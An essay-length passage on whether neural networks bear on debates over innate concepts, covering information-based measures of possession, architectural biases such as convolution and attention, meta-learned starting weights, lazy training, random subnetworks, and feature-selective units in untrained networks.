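Rule and Piantadosi agree with Carey that Rey's usage makes the dispute verbal. They apply the philosopher David Chalmers's test of banning the disputed words, here "innate" and "possession", and seeing whether any disagreement remains. They also point out that Alan Turing raised much the same puzzle in 1950. A machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will respond to anything that might happen to it, so it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing answered that learning changes only rules of "ephemeral validity". In a network, the weights are ephemeral in this sense, while the procedure for updating them stays the same.

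Their own proposal is to treat possession as a matter of degree, which they illustrate with word processors. An ordinary one can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, but only if somebody types it in, which takes about 587,000 bits of information. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Another also has a button that produces the whole book. It must already contain the text in some form, so it needs hardly any information from the user. A third has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, which the user has to press in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, so this takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. All three programs have a keyboard, so they can produce exactly the same texts.

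Rule and Piantadosi define the degree to which a learner possesses a concept c as

T(c) − R(c).

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R(c) is how much of it the learner still has to get from the environment. The chapter program is only 57 bits short of the whole book. For a program with a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, the paper gives R as 36,316 bits, which would mean the program possesses 94 per cent of the text. That value of R seems to have been calculated with natural logarithms. In bits, R is log₂(4,850!), or about 52,400, so the program possesses about 91 per cent.

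The measure also shows why it is wrong to count everything reachable as already possessed. If you pick four avocados and then have ten, you started with six, but counting the avocados you could pick as ones you already had would mean you started with ten.

A minimal system that can carry out any computation could represent CARBURETOR, but it would have to get nearly all the information from outside, perhaps from a class on car repair, so at first it barely possesses the concept. The bunting's navigation system could never represent CARBURETOR however much information it got, so R is infinite. Some concepts fall between these extremes because a learner's existing habits of thought make them harder to acquire. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people may need more information to learn relativity than it takes to specify it, in which case their degree of possession would be negative.

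### Measuring possession in a network

The measure gives a sensible result for the vowel detector. If all 67 million groups of letters are equally likely, specifying one takes 26 bits. Suppose that after training, one of 80 hidden units responds to exactly the five vowels. Another part of the system could then use the category by picking out that unit, like one of the unlabelled buttons, which takes log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. The network therefore possesses the other 20 or so bits. Before training, it would be very unlikely to have a unit that matched the vowels exactly, so it would possess almost none of the 26 bits.

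Rey's notion of possession doesn't distinguish between a concept being in the space of weights and the learner having the information needed to pick it out. The space contained VOWEL from the start, but not the information needed to pick it out, much of which came from the text. A high degree of possession therefore doesn't show that a concept is innate, since the learner may have got the information from earlier experience. The degree of possession before any experience would be a better guide.

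The measure works less well for very small cases. One way to estimate R for an untrained unit is from p, the share of random weight settings that compute a given function, which Mingard and colleagues used as a prior. R is then −log₂ p. The results below are for the single unit with two inputs, with its weights and bias drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. T is 4 bits for every function because there are 16 possible functions.

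| Function | Share of random settings | R, in bits | T − R, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Green or triangular | 4.2% | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| Green and triangular | 1.5% | 6.1 | −2.1 |
| Green or triangular but not both | 0% | Infinite | Minus infinity |

The last row is what one would want, since no amount of training can teach this unit XOR. But it seems odd to say that the unit has a negative degree of possession of "green and triangular", which it can easily learn from four examples. The negative number depends on treating all 16 functions as equally likely when calculating T. Rule and Piantadosi note that, on some standard ways of measuring information, a different choice would change T by no more than a constant. A constant of a few bits is negligible for *The Hobbit*, but it can change the sign of the result for a four-bit function.

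Fodor would object more basically that this measure treats a change in belief as learning a concept. Suppose the subject in the "flurg" experiment at first thinks the word is equally likely to mean any of four colours. She needs two bits to pick out green. Once she has ruled out two of the other colours, she needs only one, so on this measure she possesses GREEN to a greater degree than before. Rule and Piantadosi accept this result. They think Fodor drew too sharp a line between learning a concept and fixing a belief, and that anything that makes a concept easier to select counts as partly acquiring it. But the subject could think about green things throughout, and only her belief about what the word meant changed.

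The measure therefore doesn't distinguish between a concept becoming easier to select and a concept becoming available for the first time. This difference matters for networks because, before training, no hidden unit separated the vowels from the other letters, so the rest of the network had nothing to select. The number of bits gained measures how much information training added about the category, but Fodor could accept that number and still deny that a vowel detector is a concept.

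## What the architecture and learning rule build in

At the 2005 symposium, Rogers said the groupings in his simulations depended on the initial features, the architecture, the starting weights and the learning rule. These are better candidates for something innate than the space of possible weights, because each helps explain why training produced one category and not another.

### Weights, wiring and timing

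Jeffrey Elman and his co-authors sorted claims about innateness into three levels by how much information the genes would have to supply. Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998) summarise the scheme in *Innateness and Emergentism* and give each level a counterpart in artificial networks. The last column of the table below applies the scheme to NETtalk.

| What is innate | In a brain | In a network | In NETtalk |
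|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | Fine connections in the cortex | Starting weights | Random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers, pathways between regions | Type of unit, learning rule, layers, wiring | Seven-letter window, 80 hidden units, gradient descent |
| Timing | When cells divide and regions mature | Order of examples, changes in step size, schedule for adding units | Order of the training words |

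Bates and colleagues think that only the first level could hold anything as detailed as an innate grammar, and that the evidence is against it. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, far too many for the genes to specify one by one. They allowed for a million genes, and biologists now count only about 20,000 that code for proteins. Experience also shapes the cortex a great deal. When surgeons redirect signals from an animal's eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part develops visual maps. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, argue instead that research on how brains reorganise supports nativism.

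By this scheme NETtalk had no innate representations, since its weights started out random. But Rogers's "initial features" don't fit the scheme neatly. Bates and colleagues count a brain region's sources of input and its outputs as architecture, so NETtalk's output units would be architecture too, even though the three units for vowel height already come close to marking the vowels. A network can therefore start with random weights and still have built-in representations.

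### Which nativism a network could refute

In *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism* (1990), the philosophers William Ramsey and Stephen Stich sort nativism into levels by the kind of bias each attributes to the learner. They discuss how children learn grammar. Chomsky had argued that experience gives children too little evidence to learn it from.

Minimal nativism, the weakest grade of nativism, holds only that children have a strong innate bias towards some grammars and against others. The sentences a child hears fit countless grammars that differ on which other sentences are grammatical. Children in the same community still end up with much the same grammar, so something must bias them towards it.

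Anti-empiricism adds that this bias is more than a preference for simplicity and the other virtues scientists look for in a theory. In Chomsky's argument, a scientist has everything the child hears but is not allowed to learn the language herself. She could think of the right grammar, but also of wrong ones that are just as simple and fit the evidence just as well. For example, someone who has heard three funny stories may say she didn't like "the one about Max". English speakers know that "one" here can mean "story" or "funny story". According to the linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot, an equally simple grammar would allow only the first reading, and children are unlikely to hear anything that rules it out.

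Rationalism, the strongest grade, holds that the bias is specific to language and useless for learning anything else.

No network could refute minimal nativism. A network that generalised from a child's evidence as a child does would have to be strongly biased, so it would be another example of what minimal nativism claims. Anti-empiricism could also survive, but its defenders would have to look for pairs of equally simple networks, instead of pairs of grammars, that agree on what children hear and disagree elsewhere. A network could threaten only rationalism, and only if its architecture, starting weights and learning rule were not tailored to language. Ramsey and Stich add that much the same network would also have to do well in fields remote from language.

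Today's language models meet part of this condition, because engineers use the same basic architecture for images and proteins. But Ramsey and Stich had in mind a network trained on the kind of evidence a child gets. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) estimate in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that modern language models need five to six orders of magnitude more language than a child hears. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) ran a fairer test in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, training networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. On one set of paired sentences, leaving out those that tested repeated phrases, networks with random starting weights preferred the grammatical sentence 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is real progress from modest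 data, but well short of what one would expect from a native speaker, so rationalism about children is still an open question.

The two schemes classify different things. If some pattern of wiring helped only with language, rationalism would be true even if every starting weight were random. Bates and colleagues are right that random weights contain no detailed grammar, but a learner with no built-in grammar can still be specialised for learning one.

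### Convolution and attention

Many networks that classify images use convolution. A detector with a few weights takes a small patch of the image as its input, and the network applies the same detector to every patch. Take a single row of pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, and a detector that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right:

- The row 0 0 1 1 1 1 gives the outputs 0 1 0 0 0.
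- The row 0 0 0 1 1 1 gives the outputs 0 0 1 0 0.

Moving the edge one pixel to the right moves the response one place to the right and changes nothing else. A later unit that takes the largest response in the row gives 1 wherever the edge is. The gradient for each weight is the sum of the contributions from all the patches, so a training example with an edge in one corner changes the network's response to edges everywhere.

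On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a convolutional detector three pixels square has nine weights and produces 676 outputs. If each output had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 529,984 weights. Some setting of those weights would compute exactly what the convolution does, so convolution only narrows what the layer can express, by removing the settings that treat one position differently from another.

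Convolution therefore builds in equal treatment of every position, but not any category of object. The detector's weights start out random, so before training it might not even respond to edges.

The psychologist Gary Marcus nevertheless counted convolution as support for nativism. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, who had developed it for networks trained by gradient descent, Marcus quoted LeCun's description of it as "a priori knowledge of the task". Buckner (2023) replies in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that an empiricist can accept such a bias if it also applies to other tasks, including ones that have nothing to do with space. It also builds in far less than the innate knowledge that Descartes and Leibniz believed in, which covered more or less all of Euclidean geometry. Buckner is more suspicious of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, because its designers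 tuned the size of its convolutions specifically to Go.

Buckner seems right that convolution is general, but it still assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would break this assumption, so a convolutional network would lose its advantage. A network in which every unit has its own connection to every pixel would learn as well as before, because the order of the pixels makes no difference to it.

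Attention, the central operation in current language models, assumes less. For each word, the network calculates a score for every word that may affect it, based on the patterns of activity for the two words. It then turns the scores into proportions:

proportion for word j = e^(score of j) / the sum of e^(score) over all the words.

The network uses these proportions to mix information from the other words into the pattern for the first. Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", and that only the two nouns matter. If "keys" has a score of 2 and "cabinet" a score of 0, their proportions are 88 and 12 per cent, so the plural noun contributes most of the information although it is further away.

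The attention formula does not include the distance between words. Engineers have to supply the positions of the words separately, and in models that predict the next word they also block information from later words. Without these additions, reordering the words only reorders the results. Attention can connect the first word of a sentence to the tenth in one step, while a convolution that covers three words cannot. But training has to supply what convolution builds in, such as the importance of neighbouring words. Attention still builds in some structure, because the network uses the same weights to calculate scores at every position, but it does not build in nouns, verbs or rules of agreement.

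### General-purpose or special-purpose

Everyone in the current dispute accepts that the mind starts with some innate structure. Laurence and Margolis point out that a mind with none couldn't learn anything, and that if empiricism required believing in such a mind, there would be no empiricists. They quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even a behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

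Laurence and Margolis, who are nativists, think the two sides disagree about what the innate structure is for. Empiricists think people get nearly all their concepts from a few general-purpose systems, which produce concepts of number from some experiences and concepts of agents from others. Nativists add innate concepts, or innate systems that specialise in a subject such as number, faces or food. Many of these systems are for learning. Laurence and Margolis deny that the concept PASTA is innate, for example, but allow that an innate system for food may help people acquire it. They classify Rogers and McClelland as moderate empiricists, who accept a few special cases such as an innate liking for the taste of fat and sugar.

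Buckner, an empiricist, proposes that simple concepts first come from sensory input through transformations that are not specific to any subject. He measures how specialised an innate system is by the range of inputs it responds to. A mechanism that flicks out an animal's tongue only at flies is highly specialised, while a memory that can store any experience is general. On this measure, it doesn't matter whether evolution originally favoured a bias because it helped with, say, spatial reasoning. But the range of inputs is hard to count. Convolution suits pictures and sound recordings but not a list of unrelated facts, and Buckner's measure doesn't settle whether the inputs it suits form one domain or many. He accepts that one person may call a view "slightly nativist" while another calls the same view "mostly empiricist".

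Buckner thinks the success of deep learning makes empiricism considerably more plausible. Majer and Childers (2023), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, conclude that it gives empiricists no strong encouragement. When a general-purpose network masters a task, that shows the task doesn't require a specialised system, at least given as much data as the network had. Infants have much less, so they may still rely on one.

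Fodor's dispute with his critics is different. Laurence and Margolis call his radical nativism an outlier even among nativists. They think specialised systems help people learn concepts, a view he rejected. His charge of circularity applies equally to a mind with fifty specialised systems and a mind with a single general one, if both learn by testing hypotheses. His argument would therefore be unaffected if empiricists were right about general-purpose systems. In the transcript from the Cognitive Science Society, he claims that empiricists since Locke had taken the argument about primitives for granted, and cites Hume as holding that primitive concepts are innate.

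Buckner offers a milder reading of Fodor, on which the mind starts with a stock of symbolic placeholders and experience attaches information to them. The placeholders would be like a fixed number of hidden units whose roles are not yet set by training. On this reading, radical nativism would become a claim about architecture, and would no longer include the radical claim that the concept CARBURETOR itself is innate, rather than just a spare symbol.

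### Starting weights that carry a bias

McCoy and Griffiths used training to put a bias into a network's starting weights, which need not be random. They began with a program that generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program builds the rules from a few primitives, such as joining and repeating strings, and produces simple rules more often than complicated ones.

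The researchers then ran 25,000 episodes of meta-learning. In each episode, they copied the network, trained the copy on strings from a new language and measured its errors on other strings from that language. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that a fresh copy would learn the language better. Starting from the resulting weights, the network could learn many languages quickly through ordinary training.

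They tested these networks on 56 formal languages that Yuan Yang and Piantadosi had used to test a Bayesian program. To do equally well, networks with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program, while networks with the learned starting weights needed nearly as few as the program. Both had the same architecture and the same training on each test language, so the difference must come from the starting weights. When the researchers removed repetition from the primitives and ran the procedure again, the networks did much worse on eight languages that required repetition.

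The benefit for English was small when the networks trained on all 8.6 million words. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 19.75 to 19.66. The benefit was larger for small networks trained on little data. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report a drop from 57.4 to 51.2 for networks with 64 hidden units trained on one thirty-second of the text. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the published version, argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English.

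Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, applied the method to concepts like Fodor's GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. They generated 10,000 concepts for objects with up to four yes-or-no features, using logical formulas and favouring short ones. They then gave the network a task from a well-known psychology experiment, in which people saw nine labelled objects and classified all 16 possible objects. With the learned starting weights, the network's answers accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers. With random weights they accounted for none, because the network gave every object the same probability, 0.52. In another experiment, the network with learned starting weights accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in people's final judgements, compared with 95 per cent for a Bayesian model.

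This tests fast learning more than the learning of new concepts. Sixteen objects can be divided into two labelled groups in only 65,536 ways, and the 10,000 training concepts were weighted towards simple ones, so a concept like GREEN OR TRIANGULAR had probably appeared many times during training.

Researchers disagree about what the learned weights contain. McCoy and Griffiths say they contain a Bayesian prior that favours simple languages. Goodale and colleagues tested this by preparing starting weights on 5,000 languages, and found no clear difference between making the simple languages more frequent and making the complex ones more frequent. They also found that preparing a network on a single language worked at least as well as using all 5,000 if that language required something like counting. In AⁿBⁿCⁿ, for example, some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs and then the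 same number of Cs. Single languages that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can handle gave little benefit.

Goodale and colleagues conclude that the weights contain useful mechanisms, such as counters, and not a preference for simplicity. The networks in all these language experiments were LSTMs, which process a string one symbol at a time and can keep a running count. The same procedure did not help GRUs, which have a similar design but cannot count in this way. This result fits their explanation well, although they did not look for counters in the hidden layers.

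*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a prior gives a probability to every hypothesis, while a set of starting weights is only one hypothesis. Brief training may act like a prior by keeping the weights near their starting point and so favouring nearby solutions. Well and colleagues reply that the proof of this covers only a simple linear case, and that nothing guarantees a match with the intended prior. In the original study, McCoy and Griffiths trained for only 6 to 15 passes on the smaller sets of examples. When Well and colleagues continued training for longer, the networks' errors on new strings increased, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings.

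After training on 1,000 strings of the form AⁿBⁿ, with n no higher than 16, a network put the end of the string in the right place only up to n = 38. So it could count well beyond its examples but not without limit, whereas the Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any n.

Even on the critics' account, favourable starting weights make a real difference. This complicates the scheme of Bates and colleagues, which treats starting weights as where innate knowledge would be held. The learned starting weights seem to make a range of languages easier to learn without holding knowledge of any particular one. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that human biases take this form or that people acquire them this way.

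Fodor might take the counters as support for his view, because a network that starts with a counter could learn AⁿBⁿ by using an existing primitive. But when meta-learning began, the networks had random weights and no counters, though their architecture made counting possible. If Goodale and colleagues are right, gradient descent built the counters too.

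## What an untrained network already contains

A nativist can argue that a network's random starting weights may already contain something useful. A large network has many thousands of random units, and a few of them may respond to vowels or faces by chance. Training might then only select those units and give them more influence.

An untrained network can "contain" a feature in several senses. The feature may be present, meaning that some unit already responds to the property. It may be only decodable, meaning that no unit responds to the property, but a classifier trained on the activity of many units could recover it. Or it may be only possible, meaning that the network would need different weights before either of these was true.

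Categories are often easy to decode from untrained hidden units. Suppose 80 hidden units with random weights receive one letter at a time. Because there are more units than letters, the 26 patterns of activity will almost certainly differ enough for an output unit to learn any grouping of them, whether it is the vowels or an arbitrary set such as B, K and W.

### Lazy training

Training can succeed while hardly changing the hidden units at all. Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on the input x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the weights at the start. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀,

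f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output on x would change with each weight. It depends only on the input and the initial weights, so each entry is a fixed feature of the input. Training only sets how much of each feature to add. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when this approximation holds throughout.

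A model with two weights, u and v, shows how that can happen. Its output is α(uv − 1), where α is a fixed scale. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the target is 1. If α is 1, training has to raise both weights to about 1.41, where the formula above gives 0.83 instead of 1. If α is 100, the weights only have to reach 1.005, and the formula gives 0.998. With a large scale, tiny changes in the weights are enough to reach the target, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over tiny changes.

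For squared error, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy if

κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is far below 1. In the example κ is 1/(2α), or 0.5 for the small scale and 0.005 for the large one. Larger initial weights have a similar effect to a larger α. In a three-layer network of ReLU units without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the scale by eight, so training becomes lazier, provided the initial output stays small.

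In a wide network, each hidden unit may need to change only slightly, because many units contribute to the output. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose summed output is multiplied by some factor, κ is at most 1/√m + 1/(m × factor), up to a constant. With 10,000 units and a factor of 1/√m, this bound is 0.02, and training is lazy. With a factor of 1/m, it is about 1, and the hidden units can change a lot however wide the layer is. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved in 2018 that training becomes lazy in networks with standard random weights as the widths of all their layers grow without limit.

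The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also matters. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that under the standard settings an infinitely wide network cannot both learn features and keep its output bounded. Small steps leave the features unchanged. Larger steps make the output grow in proportion to the square root of the width after a single update, a factor of about 100 for 10,000 units. Yang and Hu fix this by dividing the output by that square root and using a step size that does not shrink with width. The hidden features then change from the first step, and the output stays bounded.

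Chizat and colleagues compared the two regimes in a small experiment. They trained a network with 20 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With small initial weights, the hidden units turned until they pointed in the teacher's three directions. With large initial weights, the network fitted the training examples almost as well, but its hidden units hardly moved and never lined up with those directions. In a larger version of the task, with inputs of 100 numbers, the error on new examples increased with the size of the initial weights.

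They also trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and the last row comes from earlier work by others.

| Method | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0 | 61.7 |
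| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Classifier on fixed random features | – | 84.2 |

Fixed features do not explain the whole gap. The lazy networks did badly even on their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a technical problem with the linear approximation. Another method that used fixed random features reached 84.2 per cent, so a good deal of image classification needs no new features. But the best results in the table came from networks that changed their features.

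Current large models seem to learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that networks with the standard settings do so in practice, and suggests that this is because real networks have finite width and engineers train them with larger steps than the infinite-width theory allows. Yang and Hu's scaling, which is designed to preserve feature learning as networks grow, has also become more popular in recent research. This evidence is based on the settings people use, not on a measurement of how much a large language model's features change during training.

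Lazy training fits Fodor's view that people can only recombine the primitive concepts they already have, because it starts with a fixed stock of features and learns only how to weight them. In a lazily trained network, the vowels would be decodable both before and after training, but no hidden unit would become a vowel detector. On the evidence so far, however, lazily trained networks do worse than the ones people use.

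### Good networks inside random ones

Lazy training changes the weights a little, but Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left a network's random weights unchanged and only removed connections.

Their method gives every connection a score as well as a random weight. To classify an image, the program uses the connections with the highest scores in each layer, say the top 30 per cent, and ignores the rest. It then works out which way the input to each unit should move to reduce the error. If the signal along a connection would push the unit that way, the connection's score goes up, and otherwise it goes down. This applies to the ignored connections too, so they can come back into use. The update is ordinary gradient descent, apart from an approximation needed because each connection is either used or ignored, but it changes the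 scores and never the weights.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, part of a Wide ResNet-50 network with random weights classified 73.3 per cent of new images correctly. That part contained 20.6 million of the network's 69 million weights. ResNet-34, a trained network of about the same size as that part, scored the same. Training all of Wide ResNet-50 in the usual way gives 78.1 per cent. The 73.3 per cent result depended on giving all the weights in a layer the same size and randomizing only their signs. With weights drawn from a bell curve, the figure was 67.95 per cent. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, part of a sufficiently wide random network did as well as the whole network did after training.

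The related lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, is that a network contains small parts that would train well from their initial weights, whereas the parts that Ramanujan and colleagues found need no training.

They use a counting argument to explain why such parts should exist. Suppose a randomly chosen part has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network. With S parts, the probability that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, which soon becomes negligible as the network gets wider because S grows so fast. For example, a layer with just 100 connections has about 3 × 10²⁵ subsets of 30.

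Training selects a network in the sense that the program chooses among connections that already exist. The nativist will say that the good network was therefore there all along and that training did nothing more than select it. But a random string of letters about 26 times as long as *The Tempest* would probably contain the whole play, if you were allowed to cross out letters. The string wouldn't explain the play, because deciding which letters to cross out takes at least as much information as typing the play.

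By the same calculation, choosing 30 per cent of the image network's 69 million connections takes about 61 million bits, roughly a hundred times what Rule and Piantadosi calculated for *The Hobbit*. This is an upper limit on the information the search adds, since many different choices might work equally well. Any information it adds about dogs and teapots comes from the labelled photographs, because the random weights contain none. By their measure, the untrained network possesses very little of the classifier.

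Saying that no weight changes is also slightly misleading, because removing a connection has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. The procedure therefore searches for a set of weights in which each weight is either zero or its initial value. Adam Gaier and David Ha went further and gave every connection in a network the same weight. By searching for a good pattern of connections, they got about 92 per cent of handwritten digits right. The pattern of connections, like the weights, can evidently hold information about a task.

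Before the search, the network does not compute the good part's features anywhere. A hidden unit in the full random network adds up signals from all its connections, including the 70 per cent that the search will remove, so it responds to different inputs than the same unit does in the pruned network. When Ramanujan and colleagues kept nearly all the connections, the outputs were no better than random. At the start these features are only possible, so they add nothing to the nativist's earlier appeal to the space of weights.

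### Units tuned to number and faces

The nativist has a better case if single units in a random network already respond to something meaningful. Several groups have reported such units in untrained versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network for recognising objects.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained AlexNet and showed it pictures of between 1 and 30 dots. Some units responded most to a particular number. Because pictures with more dots usually also have more ink, the researchers used three sets of pictures to separate number from such features. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* interprets the result as suggesting that repeated convolution and pooling can cancel out differences in these features. If so, the tuning depends more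 on the architecture than on any particular random weights.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, think that number-selective units are a product of the statistics used to find them. They were criticising a 2019 study by Nasr and colleagues of a network trained to recognise objects, but they also ran the same test on an untrained network. A unit counts as number-selective if its response differs significantly between numbers but not between the three sets of pictures. With seven pictures for each combination of number and set, 9.6 per cent of units in the trained network passed, and 12.8 per cent in the untrained one. The share in the trained network fell to about 2 per cent with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. The share in the untrained network also dropped steeply.

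Zhang and Wu blame the small number of pictures compared with the 37,632 units. But only about 1 per cent of units would pass the first half of the test by chance, so chance can't account for 12.8 per cent. The second half seems a likelier explanation. It requires that dot size, spacing and shape have no detectable effect, and with seven pictures a real effect is easy to miss. With more pictures, the effect becomes detectable and the unit fails. The stricter test may therefore be too strict, because with enough pictures a trivial effect of dot size would disqualify a unit that mainly tracked number.

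A trained network can pass this test, however. When Zhang and Wu trained one to name the number of dots, 68.4 per cent of its units were number-selective, and about 60 per cent still were with 100 pictures per combination. Even this network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent when the dots varied 50 per cent more in size than they had in training. Jang and colleagues used a design similar to the one Zhang and Wu criticised, so the same objection may well apply to it. The responses of random units do seem to vary with number, along with size and spacing, and a classifier could probably recover a rough number from many of these units, but the evidence that any one of them responds to number as such is weak.

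The evidence on faces is more extensive. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed a test for responding more to faces than to the other pictures, when only about 20 should pass by chance. These units responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and they also responded more to faces in new sets of pictures that had not been used to find them. Making the spread of the initial weights much smaller or twice as large hardly changed the number of such units.

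Baek and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell faces from other things using the network's activity. With 465 face units it did almost as well as with all 43,264 units, and much better than with 465 units that had no preference. The face units therefore carry information about faces, but the detecting was done by the classifier, which the researchers had trained on labelled pictures, and not by the network itself. The classifier could also detect faces from units that preferred other objects, since a unit that is active for flowers and inactive for faces also carries information about faces, though we wouldn't call it a face detector.

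Chance also accounts for only a small part of what a trained network can do. Baek and colleagues searched an untrained network for units that preferred any of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, and found them for 39. These categories tended to be things with a simple, distinctive overall shape, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Training on pictures with added faces made the face units more selective, while training on pictures with few or no faces made them less selective. In both cases the network ended up with fewer face units. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weakly tuned ones, which would be a real case of selection.

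Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute that untrained networks already contain category-selective units. They looked for units that responded much more to faces, bodies or scenes than to every other category, then checked those units on a separate set of pictures. They found such units reliably in a wide range of trained networks, but found none in 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five random starts each). With a lower threshold, they found some units in the untrained networks, but the units' preferences did not consistently carry over to the new pictures.

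The strict threshold doesn't contradict Baek and colleagues, who claimed only a modest preference. The failure to carry over does contradict them, since their units passed that kind of check, and it isn't clear which differences between the two experiments explain this. If Baek and colleagues are right, random networks have a weak preference for faces, which is the closest of these findings to an unlearned feature. It would still be a strange kind of innate knowledge, because the random weights favour faces for their simple layout and would favour anything else with such a layout. On Shea's theory of content, described earlier, the units would correlate with faces but not represent them.

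### Sparse autoencoders and random transformers

Researchers often look for features in language models with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, because a single unit in these models often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more features than units and stores each feature as a direction in the joint activity of many units. For example, two units could store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. As long as only one feature is active at a time, the two activity levels show which one it is.

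A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. Researchers run text through the language model and record the activity x in one layer at every token, which is a word or part of a word. They then train a second network to reproduce x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction and each z says how strongly that direction is active. There are many more directions than the layer has units. To stop the autoencoder from using them all at once, the training penalises the total of the z's, or allows only a fixed number of them to be above zero. Each z is called a latent. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for, so researchers find out afterwards what a latent responds to. They give a language model the passages that activate it most, ask for an explanation, and score the explanation by how well it predicts where else the latent is active.

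A high interpretability score may not show that a model has learned meaningful features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. (Transformers are the attention-based networks behind current language models.) They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In many cases the trained and random models had similar scores, though the difference was clearer in the smallest models than in the largest.

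The latents in the random and trained models were quite different. In the random models, most latents responded to one token or very few. One responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in a passage about tennis coaches, another about simulators, and an advertisement for Asics shoes. In the trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had explanations that fitted well. One responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development agencies. The latents in the random models did not become more varied from layer to layer.

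It makes sense that a random transformer has a direction for "trainers", because the model receives each token as its own list of numbers, and random layers can scramble these lists without making them identical. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random list, and the scores fell to near chance. The feature therefore comes from the way the input is encoded, just as NETtalk had a unit for every letter because its designers gave it one. Heap and colleagues also found some support, in small simulations, for the possibility that random layers make their inputs look sparser than they were.

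*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but held part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored similarly for identifying given concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). This is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because one of the restricted versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn.

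Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many each autoencoder found. Three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. The autoencoders found the common features but missed nearly all the rare ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity fairly well using directions that are mostly not the model's own.

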